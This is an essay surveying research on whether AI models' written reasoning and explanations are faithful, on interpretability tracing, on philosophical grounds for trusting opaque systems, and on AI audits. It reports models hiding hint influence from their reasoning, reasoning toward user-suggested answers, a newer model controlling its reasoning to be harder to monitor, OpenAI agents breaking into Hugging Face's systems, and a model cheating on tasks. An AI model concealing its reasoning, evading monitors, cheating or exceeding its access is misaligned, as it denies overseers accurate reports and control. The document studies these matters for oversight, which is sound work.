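### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. They asked a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model chose B without the hint and C with it, the hint had probably changed its answer, and an honest account of the reasoning would mention it.

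According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't take detail as a sign of honesty. In a further experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints used them more often but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

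Young repeated the main experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, asking each 498 questions without a hint and with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 per cent of the total. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These rates are approximate, because three automatic ways of grading the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

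The models mentioned hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, by a keyword count. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress mention of the hints in their answers. Brevity seems a simpler explanation, since a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

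*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions instead of artificial planted hints, and looks for contradictions in models' reasoning. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when asked the reverse question. Each argument might look plausible alone, but something other than the rivers' lengths must have influenced at least one of the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

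### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a model had written so far with what its internal activity already revealed. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from that activity. They also had another language model read only the text and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

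On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the reader could. The model had already settled on an answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at closer to the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where 0 means that they improved equally fast. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

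These results suggest that written reasoning is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model needed the writing to reach it. They also fit the low rates in the hint experiments, since a model that can adopt an expert's answer doesn't need to work through the problem. But a probe that predicts a model's answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

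An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people or programs predict what a model will do next. Suppose a model says a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and guesses what the first will say about a similar patient whose record differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

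If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, its accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, this share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how a model decides.

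However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Nothing in its explanation suggested that it would, and the researchers discovered the inconsistency only by asking the second question.

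*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests can measure the faithfulness of such explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. This is a good reason to repeat each question many times, but a weaker reason to dismiss an average over thousands of pairs. Still, a patient can't tell from that average whether the explanation she received is misleading.

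### Reasoning that a reader cannot judge

Even when an account of the reasoning is faithful, its reader must still be able to spot mistakes in it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of security faults in code (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*). The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the panel agreed with the human verdict in 42 per cent of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53 per cent. Of 34 incorrect analyses by three models, the panel marked only 4 as incorrect.

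One of those analyses concerned a program in C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a zero. According to the analysis, an extra zero in the middle would make the program reserve too little space and then overrun it. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same zero as the function that measures it, so the copy fits. The panel unanimously accepted the mistaken argument, and two human reviewers rejected it. The samples were small, at most 59 cases per model, but the example shows that a reader can believe a plausible, mistaken argument despite having everything needed to refute it.

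Companies also check written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This use requires less accuracy because one revealing sentence may be enough, even if the rest of the account is inaccurate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its monitoring of their reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

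Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be becoming a weaker safeguard. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and is better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, though it still considered the reasoning legible and informative.

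Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 are therefore weak evidence about these newer models. Davies and Bearman recommend several tests, because written reasoning can mislead in different ways. Planted hints reveal influences that the reasoning omits. Cutting or altering the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, and rewording it shows whether the exact words carry hidden information. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports results from a full set of such tests.

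### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces part of the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 nearest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

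They then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign of it in their trace. They suggest that the model had learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and had learned to do sums separately.

The model's explanation misdescribes what happened inside the model, but it is a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95. Anyone can follow the carrying and confirm the answer, so the explanation passes Peirce's logical criticism. It would also help an observer predict the model's answers to other sums, as long as the model usually gets them right. An explanation can therefore do well on a test of prediction while misdescribing the mechanism.

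The misdescription matters to someone who wants to know where the model will fail. The method in the trace works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because other numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 away from that sum. If the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the model would choose 85, the nearest number ending in 5, and its answer would be 10 too low. A person who slips while carrying can make the same error, but for a different reason and on different sums. The trace shows which errors to look for, but it doesn't show that the estimate is always close enough. For two numbers below 100, a tester can check this by trying all 10,000 pairs.

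Other arguments fail as soon as someone checks them. In another experiment, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine. The user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The trace shows the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. A calculator gives about 0.755 in radians and 0.921 in degrees, so the step is wrong either way. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the number that the user suggested, and the model's reasoning always arrived at the new number. A tester with no access to the network could have found this dependence by changing the number too.

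### How much of a large model researchers can trace

Researchers have understood a few small networks almost completely, but tracing a large model shows only part of its calculation for one input at a time. *Circuit Tracing* describes tracing a "replacement model", in which components that are easier to interpret imitate parts of the original. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million of these components, called features, which often respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 5.

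The replacement doesn't imitate the original perfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining how these arise, so they could not find out why the model used the suggested answer in the cosine example. They got a satisfying result for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

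Researchers check a trace by suppressing or replacing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as expected. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's features for Texas become active and it answers "Austin". When researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas features affect the answer, though the trace also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

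Such experiments can mislead if they put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that a faithful account should predict the effects of interventions, and that training should have prepared the model for the altered states. Lindsey and colleagues often set features to negative multiples of their usual values, which may not meet the second condition. Their evidence is still much better than an untested explanation.

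By 2026 researchers had automated more of the tracing, but it was still incomplete. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that all earlier tracing relied on people's ad hoc interpretation of each feature. Their program groups the features, describes each group in words and scores the descriptions. It found interpretable mechanisms for tasks that people had already analysed, and identified groups of features that made a model with 8 billion weights give harmful advice. But when Li and colleagues used seven kinds of analysis to study how hints from an authority changed models' answers, none isolated a compact mechanism. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it.

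Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's top answer was visual disturbances. The trace of this answer contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not named. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor can learn from a successful trace like this which diagnosis influenced the model's answer, but must still examine the patient to find out whether she has pre-eclampsia.

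Lindsey and colleagues warn that theirs was a textbook case and that doctors should not rely on such answers without expert involvement. They add that failing to find a dangerous mechanism should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model, because their method could easily have missed one.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

In his work on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. A language model can be opaque even to someone who has all its weights, because she doesn't know what they contribute to its answers.

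People can sometimes trust a computer's result without being able to follow how it was reached. Nobody can follow every step of the computer calculations behind the four-colour theorem, but people can follow the proof that the program is sound. A language model giving medical advice has no such proof, so people need other grounds for trusting it.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an alternative, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is also about simulations. They argue that people can be justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones, even if they can't follow the process. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from its record of past successes and failures, from expert knowledge, and from checks on whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether it matches the world, and whether its results survive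 small changes in its assumptions. Their view therefore allows a good deal of inspection. It also applies less easily to language models, which have no agreed equations to compare with the code.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends relying on results in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine has often relied on plausible but mistaken theories about how treatments work, so he thinks that requiring explanations when that makes a system less accurate could harm patients. He asks for careful empirical studies of how well a system performs a specific task.

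The comparison with aspirin is persuasive for a fixed system with a narrow use. Aspirin doesn't change from year to year, but companies replace their language models every few months, and a new model may lack a property that its predecessors had, as GPT-6 Astra's reasoning shows. People also ask a model about far more subjects than any trial could cover.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman point out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types, and these may differ in reliability. Suppose a model recommends a dose of medicine for a child whose parent wrote in Welsh. Its record might be excellent for medical questions in general, worse for children's doses, and unknown for children's doses in Welsh. The parent can't tell from the record alone which of these categories to use. Choosing one requires knowing which differences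 affect the model's answers, and that is partly a question about how the model works.

A program's good record on past cases can mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. A program that learned readable rules from past cases concluded that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in those cases because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the rule to send such patients home, they would have removed the treatment that kept the death rate low.

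More tests on the hospital's old records would have confirmed the rule, since the same treatment had affected all of them. People noticed the problem because they could read the rule and knew something about asthma. The team had also trained a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it because it might have learned the same rule, or a worse one, without anyone being able to see it. London could correctly reply that a trial of the actual decision would have exposed the mistake where the old records could not. But that trial would have put patients at risk to find a mistake that a doctor could see by reading a one-line rule.

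### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversing machine with no reasoning inside it. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The list would be too long to build, since even with only 1,000 sensible replies to each remark, ten remarks would produce 10^30 conversations. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, yet he argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. He concluded that intelligence must depend partly on how a machine produces its behaviour.

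This argument does not extend to validity. A machine could look up the sum of any two whole numbers below 100 in a table with 10,000 rows. Its answer of 95 for 36 + 59 would be right, although it had not added anything. The inference from "one box holds 36 apples and the other holds 59" to "together they hold 95" is just as valid when the conclusion comes from a table. Block's machine is therefore consistent with Peirce's claim that logical criticism can ignore a machine's internal workings.

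Whether sums come from a rule or a table affects how people can gain assurance about answers they have not checked. A mathematician who proves that the rule for carrying is correct has shown that it works for every sum. To verify a table of sums, she has to check each row, since a misprint in one row need not affect any other. A random sample of rows would give a fair estimate of how many are wrong, but no evidence about 136 + 59, which isn't in the table.

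The models that remembered repairs from SWE-bench Verified acted a little like Block's machine. The repairs they reproduced were as correct as if the models had worked them out. But an employer reading the score wants to know whether the model can repair faults in her own software, for which nobody has stored an answer. The score helps her only if the model used a method that also works on new problems.

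### What auditors need to see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss serious faults. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a question would affect the answer, and so search for harmful answers much more efficiently than by guessing. She can also train the model a little further to see whether safety training has only hidden its dangerous abilities. Casper and his co-authors also want auditors to see information about the training data, development methods and internal test results.

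Most of these uses don't require anyone to understand how the model works. An auditor can use the weights to search for bad inputs even if she cannot interpret a single feature. The incompleteness of tracing is therefore a weak reason to deny her access.

Supporters of outcome testing can reply that a model helps or harms people through its outputs, so an audit should measure those. Outside tests can have clear standards for passing, and they let a company protect weights that a rival or criminal might steal. They also guard against an auditor accepting a persuasive story about the internal workings and no longer checking the results. To address the security concern, Casper and his co-authors suggest that auditors could work through controlled connections or on the company's premises.

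Whether it is better to test a model's answers or inspect its weights depends on what the auditor has to establish. If a hospital wants to know how often a model misreads records like its own, it can measure the rate on a large random sample of those records, and access to the weights would add little. No practical sample can support the claim that a model will never help someone make a weapon, because testers may not have thought of the request that gets it to help. Access to the weights helps testers search for such requests, but it does not let them prove the claim either.

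Outside testing is also weak evidence about whether a model has learned to hide its misconduct. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model cheated much less, METR would want to know whether the model had improved or had learned to evade the monitors. METR says the usual pre-release tests can't settle this, because answering the question requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

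Some auditors already have more than outside access. OpenAI gave METR a model's raw reasoning and answered questions about its safety practices. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to receive raw reasoning routinely, along with enough detail about a model's design to judge whether it can do complex reasoning without writing it down. But an auditor who relies on a company's private information may not be free to publish her conclusions. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on such information. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
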